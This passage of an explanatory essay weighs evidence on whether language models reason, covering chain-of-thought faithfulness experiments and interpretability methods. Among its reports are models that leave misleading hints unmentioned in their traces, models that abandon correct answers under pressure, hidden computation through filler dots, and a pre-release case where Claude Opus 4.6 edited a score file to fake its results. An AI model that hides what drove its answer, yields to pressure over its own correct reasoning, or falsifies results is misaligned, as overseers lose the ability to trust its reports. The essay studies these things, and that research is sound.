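In the model Lanham and colleagues tested, the traces seemed to help because of their content, not because the extra tokens gave the network more computation. Replacing the traces with rows of dots didn't raise accuracy at all, while rewording them left accuracy almost unchanged.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that dots can replace written steps for a model trained to use them. In one task, the model sees a list such as 01, 10, 73, 27 and has to say whether any three entries add up to zero when it adds each digit separately and keeps only the last digit of each sum. Here the answer is yes, because 10, 73 and 27 give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10, both of which end in 0. A small model that had to answer immediately couldn't learn the harder versions, even with five times as much training. With a row of dots before the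 answer, it got 100% right. On a second task, dots raised accuracy to 94%.

The dots contain no information about the problem, but each one gives the network another position at which to calculate. For example, one position can add a pair of entries, and later positions can use the result. So a model can do useful calculations that readers can't see in its output. But the models learned this only from training examples whose sums could all be done in parallel, not from solutions in which each step depended on the one before, which is how people usually write solutions. Pfau and colleagues note that dots didn't help two commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5.

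### When a model corrects the altered step

A practical problem with our change to Answer A is that the model may notice that 508 is 100 more than the right product. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) studied what happens then in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. They took correct traces for school word problems, added 1 or 101 to a number, and let GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B continue. They checked by hand that each error would lead to a wrong answer if the model followed it.

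All three models recovered more often from the large errors. Sometimes the text identified the mistake and corrected it, and sometimes it gave the right answer without mentioning the mistake. Yee and colleagues call a silent recovery unfaithful because the text no longer supports the answer. Larger errors led GPT-4 to make more explicit corrections and fewer silent ones. With the other two models, they mainly produced more silent corrections.

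GPT-4 also recovered most often when the altered number was one it could look up earlier in the text, and least often when the same wrong number appeared twice. It apparently used the rest of the text to judge whether the number was right. So when the model recovers without mentioning the mistake, it may never have used the altered step, or it may have detected the mistake and recalculated.

The pen problem is worth testing with 399 as well as 508. Given 399, a model that uses the written product should answer 260. If its answer is consistent with 399 but not with 508 when each is used, the model is probably using the step but rejecting numbers that look badly wrong.

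### How many steps make a difference

Traces are now often hundreds of steps long, and some of those steps may affect the answer while others don't. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to measure this for each step separately. They slightly altered the numbers in a step, asked the model for the final result immediately afterwards, and recorded how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with all the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. If N is the first change in probability and S is the second, the step's score is

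½(|N| + |S|).

N measures whether the model needs the step when it already has the others. S measures whether the step can lead the model to its answer when the others are unreliable. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning altering it changed the probability by half a percentage point or less on average.

On a standard set of competition maths problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these decorative steps were checks. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model gave a wrong answer despite the check. Removing the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps preserved most of its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

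These percentages may be too high, because the method asks for the final result right after each step. An early step can matter a great deal later and still score close to zero, because the model can't yet work out the answer whether the step is right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tended to score higher. By contrast, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a study in which the influence of corrupted steps disappeared 70% to 85% of the way through the trace. Which steps seem to matter evidently depends on how researchers measure their influence.

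But a score above 0.005 doesn't mean that a step mattered much. For an older, smaller model on harder problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. These results suggest that the answer often depends mostly on a few steps. That is a good reason not to treat every line of a trace as part of the model's reasoning, but it isn't evidence that the model didn't reason. A pupil's rough work can also contain a few essential lines among repeated checks and abandoned ideas.

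### Hints that the trace leaves out

Researchers also test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B, they check whether its trace mentions the professor. When the hint is wrong and the trace leaves it out, a marker who reads the written steps won't find the cause of the wrong answer, which was the hint.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models often used hints without mentioning them. Citing their study, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* says the models revealed the hint in 1% to 20% of cases, while *Lie to Me* (2026) gives 39% for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. By either account, most traces left the hint out. Still, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned hints significantly more often than ordinary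 models did.

Newer results are more encouraging, at least for the raw trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its trace but not in its answer. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. A user who sees only the answer would miss most of these influences, while one who also reads the trace would find the hint mentioned in nearly nine out of ten cases.

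Such figures depend heavily on the choice of judge. In *Lie to Me*, 69.7% of the traces counted as faithful under one classification method and 82.6% under another. A trace can also mention a hint without revealing that the model relied on it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace can leave out a hint and still be faithful in what it does say. No short text can describe everything that happens in a network, so the omission may only make the trace incomplete. They tested three small models, and at least 80% of the traces were unfaithful by the usual standard. But when they replaced those traces with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many tests, and up to 60% in one. In those cases the trace affected the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

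Their other argument is weaker. They had the models write many traces for each question and measured the share of questions for which at least one trace mentioned the hint. With the professor's hint, one model reached about 90% after 16 traces. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces would also reach about 90%, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.9. A rare mention doesn't show that the other traces were merely incomplete. With less conspicuous hints, such as a tag in the prompt's formatting, extra traces made little difference.

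METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, argued in 2025 that traces can be very informative even if they fail these tests. Following a professor's suggestion takes no work, so a model can do it without writing about it. METR found that when hints were too complicated for models to exploit without working through them in the trace, the traces almost always showed that work. This fits what Lanham and colleagues found with algebra. A trace is a better guide to how a model reached its answer when the model couldn't have reached it without writing the trace.

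It is unclear whether training makes traces more faithful. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* suggests that rewarding correct answers may encourage faithful reasoning. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts this. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes a result that supports him, in which reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stayed the same.

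### People also misreport their reasons

People also leave out things that influenced their answers. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people had explained their own behaviour. In one of them, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% preferred the pair on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everybody denied that it had mattered.

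Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment by Norman Maier that closely resembles the hint tests. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. When they got stuck, Maier casually brushed against a cord and set it swinging. Most then quickly thought of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint afterwards, even when he pressed them.

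These people's reports left out part of what led them to the solution, but they had still reasoned, because they had to work out how a swinging cord could help. A model that leaves a hint out of its trace may also have reasoned about the question, or it may just have copied the professor's answer, and we can't tell which from the omission alone.

The comparison is limited because Maier's subjects explained themselves after solving the problem, when their explanation could no longer affect the solution. A model writes its trace first and may use it to produce the answer. People's reports are more like what a model says when a user asks afterwards why it wrote 398.

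### A right trace followed by a wrong answer

A model sometimes reaches the right answer in its trace and then gives a different one. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, found this when they challenged models' correct answers. They asked each question once, then repeated it eight times with objections that contained no new evidence, such as "Are you sure?", appeals to experts or suggestions of a wrong answer.

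In one case, Qwen3-32B correctly chose option C when asked where in the throat tonsil tissue is commonly found. After "Are you sure?", it went through the options again in its trace and concluded "The answer is C", but gave D as its final answer.

Li and colleagues looked at the first time the model gave in on each question. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the trace still supported the right answer in about half of these cases. With the separate trace switched off, the model's reasoning supported the right answer in only 13% to 15%. In 100 cases where the trace was right and the answer wrong, a second model's reading of the trace matched the original judge's 86 times. In 13 of the other 14, the second model chose no answer.

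Li and colleagues conclude that the separate trace creates the gap between reasoning and answer. Judging by the counts, most of the difference seems to have a less worrying explanation. On the first set of questions, Qwen3-32B gave in 67 times with its trace on and 179 times with it off. The reasoning was still right in about 34 of the 67 cases and 23 of the 179. With the trace on, there were therefore about 11 more cases of right reasoning with a wrong answer, but more than 120 fewer cases in which the reasoning no longer supported the right answer either.

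Chance may also explain some of the wrong answers. Li and colleagues measured the model's probabilities for each letter just before it gave its final answer. When the trace was right but the answer was wrong, the right letter still had an average probability of 82%. If the software picks a letter at random according to these probabilities, it will sometimes pick a wrong one. Li and colleagues instead think the user's suggestion of a wrong letter interferes while the model writes its reply, because the problem was worst in rounds that included such a suggestion.

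Whatever the cause, these wrong answers are poor evidence that the model couldn't reason about the question. Its trace had reached the right answer, but someone who saw only the final answer, D, couldn't have known that. They also show that a trace can fail to determine the answer even when it states its conclusion explicitly. This was less common on school maths problems, where the trace was still right in 8 of 25 cases. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the answer to such a problem is the last step of the calculation.

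### Whether traces only jog the model's memory

Subbarao Kambhampati has a more radical explanation of why traces help. He thinks that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the trace helps by adding text that makes a good answer more likely to come next. It doesn't describe a chain of thought, because there isn't one. Kambhampati compares this to people mumbling to themselves to jog their memory, where the words hardly matter as long as they bring back something useful.

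His lab's experiments give this view some support. According to Quanta Magazine, his team found in 2025 that replacing a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones didn't worsen its performance on a formal reasoning task. When they trained a model only on correct traces, it still sometimes wrote an invalid trace before a correct solution. Like the experiment with dots, this shows that a model can do well without meaningful steps, but not that models generally work that way.

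Other results are harder to explain if the words hardly matter. In the experiments by Lanham and colleagues, replacing the written steps with dots gave no benefit, rewording them did little harm, and inserting mistakes often changed the answers to algebra problems. We would expect this if the model was using the content of its trace. Kambhampati could reply that changing a number also changes what the model retrieves. After "508 − 139 =", it might recall 369 from a similar problem. We could test this with numbers so long that the model is unlikely to have seen the problem before. If its answers still followed whatever numbers we put in the trace, this retrieval would start to look like applying a rule.

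There is also a mathematical reason to think that some traces help produce the answer. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of calculations one after another before it produces a token, however many it does at the same time. Some problems, such as keeping track of five cups through a series of shuffles, need more successive calculations as they get longer. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, if a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, networks of the usual kind can't solve all problems of this type when they have to answer immediately. The networks can solve them if they write enough intermediate steps. Pfau and colleagues explain that dots don't remove this limit, because they allow more calculations at the same time but not a longer sequence of them.

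So if a model reliably solves such problems at lengths beyond what its network can handle in a single pass, its intermediate tokens must carry information. This rules out the idea that traces never matter, but it doesn't fully answer Kambhampati, who accepts that the tokens help and doubts only that they mean what they appear to mean. The proof doesn't require the tokens to be readable or to state valid steps. Merrill told Quanta Magazine that "There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense." The proof also doesn't cover short problems like 17 × 24, which a network may be able to solve without writing anything.

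### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Suppose we change 398 to 508 in the written steps and the model still writes 259. The written multiplication didn't produce the answer, but the model may have multiplied inside the network, as the model behind Answer D may have done. If so, it reasoned under a process definition. Changing the written steps can't distinguish internal multiplication from recall or a guess, because it tests only whether the answer depends on the text.

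Internal work of this kind may be common in the strongest models. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works out elementary steps internally and writes out only the crucial ones. The evidence comes from reasoning that the researchers got the model to write out, which may differ from its hidden trace. On open models, though, they found that such text worked about as well as the real trace. If the finding is right, a step missing from Astra's trace is weak evidence that the model skipped it.

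Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, found something similar when they gave unfinished traces from 12 open reasoning models to much weaker models. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its traces ranked second to last for how well the weaker models could complete them. More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, perhaps because they left out steps that only a strong model can fill in. Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception, since it was also among the most accurate and its traces helped the most.

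Outside researchers can't easily check any of this on the leading commercial models, because they see only summaries of the traces. Changing a number in a summary doesn't change the text the model used, so most of the interventions described here have been possible only on open or older models. Even with the full trace, if a model ignored it, researchers have to test new versions of the question or examine the network's internals to find out whether the model calculated the answer or remembered it.

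## Evidence from inside the model

Answer D to the pen problem is just the number 259, so it has no written steps to check or change. But if the model worked through the problem and took 17 × 24 to be 398, that number should have existed somewhere in the network before the model wrote anything. Researchers with access to a network can look for such intermediate results and see what happens when they change them.

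### How researchers read and change internal states

A language model's network has layers, usually several dozen. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer updates those numbers. At the first layer, the list records little more than which token it belongs to. By the last layer, the list for the final token determines what the model is likely to write next. The list for one token at one layer is called an internal state.

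The numbers have no labels, so researchers need a way to find out what they represent. One way is a probe, a simple test for a pattern in the numbers. To build a probe for China, researchers can record internal states while the model reads prompts that hint at China, do the same for other countries, and calculate the average difference. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) instead had the model describe its own internal states. They used a prompt from Ghandeharioun and colleagues that describes several named things and ends with a placeholder, and they replaced the placeholder's internal state with the one they wanted to read. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they concluded that the state had represented him.

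Researchers often change a model's internal states by patching, which means copying a state from one run of the model into another, or from one layer to another. Other methods split a state into "features", patterns that often correspond to a single concept, such as Texas. Researchers can then turn the Texas feature down and the California feature up while leaving most of the state unchanged.

### Three conditions for a hidden step

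Suppose we think that a model reached its answer through some unwritten intermediate result. Good evidence for this would meet three conditions:

- The intermediate result is represented in the model's internal states.
- The later computation uses it, so suppressing it disrupts the answer.
- Replacing it with a different result changes the answer to the one that would follow from the replacement.

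For Answer D, this would mean finding 398 in the network, then showing that the model no longer reliably gives 259 when we remove it and answers 369 when we replace it with 508. This is the same test as changing a number in a written trace, except that the number is inside the network.

The first condition isn't enough because a network can represent something without using it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such a state to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. The second isn't enough because suppressing part of a state may simply damage the network. A damaged network could easily give a wrong answer, but would be unlikely to give exactly the answer that fits the replacement.

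An experiment by a team at Anthropic shows why researchers have to check more than the first condition. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the method finds the internal pattern that, on average over a thousand varied prompts, makes the model more likely to write that word, now or later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are strongest in a given internal state.

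Researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for the language of the passage, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had been present in the model's internal states about equally often in all these tasks, so a probe would have found it every time, even though the model relied on it for only some of the tasks.

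### From Dallas to Austin

Two-step questions are useful for finding hidden steps because we know what the intermediate result should be. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly continued with "Austin". It may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it may have learned to associate Dallas with Austin directly.

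The researchers built a simplified copy of the network from features they could interpret and traced which features influenced which others. In the copy, Dallas led to Texas, and Texas together with "capital" led to Austin. They then tested this path in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it write something that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

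This meets all three conditions, so the model reached its answer partly through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step path. Reasoning and retrieval can therefore happen at the same time and both contribute to one answer.

Gurnee and colleagues tested 50 two-step questions, so their evidence doesn't rest on one example. In one question, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed its answer from 8 to 6. The researchers chose each replacement at random from the same category, and the answer changed to match it 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

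Replacing the intermediate result (the animal) took effect about 17% earlier in the network than replacing the answer (the number), which suggests that the model used the intermediate result before it had computed the answer. If replacing the pattern for "spider" changed the answer directly, because that pattern already contained a little of "8", both replacements should take effect at the same depth.

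The failures are harder to interpret, because a failed replacement doesn't show that the model skipped a step. In the other 30% of cases for Sonnet and Opus, the model may have used a shortcut, or the method may have replaced only part of the intermediate result. In a related test, the researchers replaced one country, animal, month or number with another across 16 kinds of question. The answer changed accordingly in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the replacement. The replacement failed most often when the original concept was weak in the states they measured.

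### The first step behind a wrong answer

The answers to all these questions were right to begin with. Biran and colleagues also studied wrong answers. For six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters, they made 82,020 questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" The performer is John Lennon, and his spouse was Yoko Ono.

The researchers first tried to exclude questions a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, they dropped the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" if a model still answered "Yoko Ono" without the song title or without the word "performer". From the remaining questions, they collected cases in which a model could name the performer of "Imagine" and could name John Lennon's spouse, but got the combined question wrong. In these cases, the model had both facts but failed to combine them.

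They then checked whether they could read the first step, John Lennon, from the model's internal state at the word "Imagine". They also checked whether they could read the right final answer, Yoko Ono, from the state at the end of the question:

| Model | First step readable when the answer was right | First step readable when the answer was wrong | Right final answer readable when the answer was wrong |
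|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 47% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 65% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 52% |

The first step could be read from inside the model nearly as often when the answer was wrong as when it was right, so something must usually have gone wrong later. Biran and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes identifies John Lennon too late. Each layer has its own settings and can retrieve only some facts. If the model identifies Lennon after the layers that could have retrieved his spouse, the later layers may be unable to supply her name.

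To test this, they took an internal state from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same token, and ran the model from there. This let the earlier layers process what the model had already computed. Depending on the model and the token, between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers became correct.

These figures use a lenient standard, counting a question as repaired if any combination of layers worked. A 32-layer network has up to 496 combinations of a later layer with an earlier one, so some of the successes may be luck. But the model had to produce one particular name, which random disturbance wouldn't often cause. The evidence that the first step came too late is more mixed. In four of the six models, it first became readable in a later layer, on average, when the answer was wrong than when it was right, but in the other two it became readable slightly earlier.

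This experiment comes closest to showing partial reasoning behind a wrong answer. The models wrote no working that could earn a method mark, but the experiment found the correct first step inside the network, in cases where the model also knew the second fact. Giving the network another chance to combine the two often produced the right answer. Someone who saw only the wrong name would have had no reason to suspect that the model had got partway there.

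This evidence isn't complete proof. The first condition was met in roughly half the wrong cases. To test the second, the researchers blocked information from passing between "Imagine" and the end of the question, and also looked for John Lennon in the model's states at the end. By at least one of their measures, they detected information passing in 71% to 95% of the wrong cases. But when the answer was already wrong, they counted any change in the model's text as a sign that the blocked information mattered. They didn't test the third condition, which would have required replacing John Lennon with another performer and checking whether the wrong answer changed to match. They also selected questions for which the model knew both facts, so we can't infer from their results how often wrong answers in general follow a correct first step.

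The repair also helps explain why written steps are useful. When a model writes "John Lennon", those words are fed back in at the first layer, so every layer can use them for the next step. Biran and colleagues think that asking the model to write out its steps would improve answers to these questions far more than their own method.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers have found intermediate results in arithmetic too. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps. Across successive layers, the strongest of the values they tracked was first 21, then 42, and finally the answer, 49. They report that patching confirmed the order. So a model that writes only a number, like the one behind Answer D, may have calculated it in several steps.

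The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest word patterns at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. At the strongest setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. On school maths problems, its accuracy fell much less when it could write a trace than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it could keep its intermediate results in the trace. Its scores on a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge hardly changed. The model can evidently do well on that kind of test without much of the internal activity it needs for two-step questions, so a high score is poor evidence that it can combine facts.

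A single addition can also have several parts. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59. One path estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and got roughly 92. Another handled only the last digits, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the right answer.

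When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers found no sign that the model had used this method, which children learn at school. They suggest that it learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and separately learned to add. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare this with people's insight into their own thinking, which is real but mostly limited to slow, step-by-step calculation. A false explanation of a sum is therefore weak evidence that the model did not calculate it.

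A mechanism like this would make characteristic mistakes. If the estimate for 36 + 59 came out at 88 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is ten too low. The 398 in Answer A is also ten too low, so perhaps the model got the last digit right and the size slightly wrong. But a pupil who made a carrying mistake could also write 398, and Lindsey and colleagues studied addition, not multiplication.

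### Does a bag of heuristics count as reasoning?

In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued that several language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They found many neurons that each responded to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raised the probability of answers that fitted it. No single neuron did the sum, but together they usually produced the right answer. The researchers concluded that the models relied on neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation.

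Millière and Rathkopf warn against assuming that a model lacks an ability because it uses a different method from ours, a mistake they call "mechanistic chauvinism". Many people would make that assumption here and say that the model isn't really adding. Millière and Rathkopf think competence depends on how general and flexible the method is. A model with a general method would be competent at addition even if no human had ever added that way, but a model that had memorised an enormous table of sums would not, because the table wouldn't help with a new sum. They accept that researchers have to start from human abilities when deciding what to look for, but not that a model has to match those abilities to count as competent.

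A bag of heuristics falls somewhere between a table and a general method. Claude's rule about 6 and 9 works for any pair of numbers with those last digits, so it covers far more cases than a memorised sum. Lindsey and colleagues also found the model using the rule when nobody had asked it to add anything. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year. When the researchers replaced the rule for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, so the rule was affecting what the model wrote.

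This is reasoning on a definition like Broome's but without the condition about consciousness, because the model derives its answer by applying rules to other information. Even if each rule is just a small lookup table, the model combines what it recalls, as pupils do with small products in long multiplication. A better reason for caution is that column addition works for numbers of any length, whereas a collection of estimates may work only for sizes the model has often seen. How widely the model can reason about sums therefore depends on how accurate it remains on longer and less familiar ones.

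### Right answers that the model doesn't give

A model sometimes gives a wrong answer when its internal states contain the right one. In 2024 Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's internal states whether its answer was correct. For some questions, the model repeatedly gave a wrong answer even though the probe could pick out the right one from a set of answers the model had generated. In these cases, the fault may lie in how the model selects its answer rather than in how it works the answer out.

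"Contain" may be too strong a word here. A probe may only show that the right answer was among the options the model had considered, or the probe may have picked up a sign of uncertainty. Orgad's team also found that probes trained on one set of questions worked poorly on others, so the team had not identified a general signal for truth.

The last column of the table above raises a similar problem. Biran and colleagues read the right final answer in 33% to 65% of the cases in which the model gave a wrong one. But their method puts the state back into the network, which processes it further. The model may sometimes have found Yoko Ono only during this extra processing. In those cases, the original state contained what the model needed to find the answer, but not the answer itself.

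Internal states can also suggest that a model has produced something false on purpose. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score, and the model instead edited the file that recorded the score. As it typed the false figures, the Jacobian lens detected the word "manipulation". This meets only the first condition, since finding the word doesn't show that it influenced what the model did. But with further tests, such evidence could help distinguish deliberate falsification from an honest mistake, which look the same from the figures alone.

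### How much the experiments cover

The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and questions. Biran and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 on two-step factual questions, which are much simpler than a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied more recent models, but these were their own company's, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments without access to the networks. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of language models, independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

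Lindsey and colleagues also selected their examples. They say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they present the successes. Even for those, they traced only a small part of what the network did. Their simplified copy doesn't match the original exactly, and it takes some of the network's workings as given instead of explaining them. So the Dallas example shows that a model can take two steps internally, but not how often models do this.

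These methods also miss things. In one experiment, Claude continued a passage with fixed line lengths and broke the lines in about the right places, so it must have tracked their length. Yet the Jacobian lens found no numbers in the model's states. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared in the states and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer to 65, but not where it broke lines. The model must have tracked line length in some other form that the method couldn't detect. So if we looked for 398 behind Answer D and found nothing, we couldn't conclude that the model had guessed.

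### Do internal states reveal thoughts?

Cappelen and Dever believe that language models reason, but they don't think this kind of research can show it. They argue that finding a representation inside a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for the model to have a mental state.

Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker whose brain contains the full rules of grammar, but who usually adapts remembered sentences and uses the rules only now and then to check and improve these shortcuts. A brain scan during a conversation would show only the shortcuts, but Cappelen and Dever say that the speaker is still following the rules. They add that the rules could even be outside the speaker's head, for instance in the way a community corrects its members. So a model may have reasoned by modus ponens even if researchers look inside it and don't find that rule.

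They are right that failing to find a step doesn't prove it was absent, but their example addresses a different question. If the speaker adapted a remembered sentence, the rules may explain why the memory was reliable, but the speaker didn't derive that sentence from them. Similarly, whether Answer D came from a calculation depends on what the network did when it produced the answer, not on what had shaped the network beforehand.

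To show that finding a representation isn't sufficient, Cappelen and Dever describe a researcher who works out which image makes part of a network respond most strongly. The image looks like a dog's snout, so the researcher says that this part detects snouts. But the researcher supplied that label, and the image is only a pattern of pixels. They also imagine discovering that neurons in the shape of Argentina light up whenever you think about Aristotle, which wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina.

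This is a good objection to evidence that meets only the first condition, but it is much weaker against evidence from replacement. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced Claude's internal pattern for France with the one for China, Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. If we replaced your Argentina-shaped neurons with Brazil-shaped ones, we wouldn't expect your beliefs about Aristotle to change in ways that fit Brazil. The pattern for France affects many answers in the way that information about France should. That is a reason to say it represents France, and it doesn't depend on what the pattern looks like to us.

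Cappelen and Dever could reply that this assumes the philosophical theory that a state represents whatever it plays the right role in responding to. They allow that research on a model's internals could support conclusions about its thoughts when combined with a philosophical argument of this kind. Someone who rejects the theory can still accept that Claude's answer depended on an internal state that came between Dallas and Austin, while leaving open whether that state was a thought.

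Even if the state was a thought, Boghossian's Taking Condition would also require something in the network to register Texas as a reason for answering Austin. The experiments show that the state for Texas leads to Austin because of what it represents, which is roughly what Kornblith requires for reasoning. They don't show that Boghossian's condition is met, and replacing Texas with California can't settle that, because the answer would change whether or not it was.
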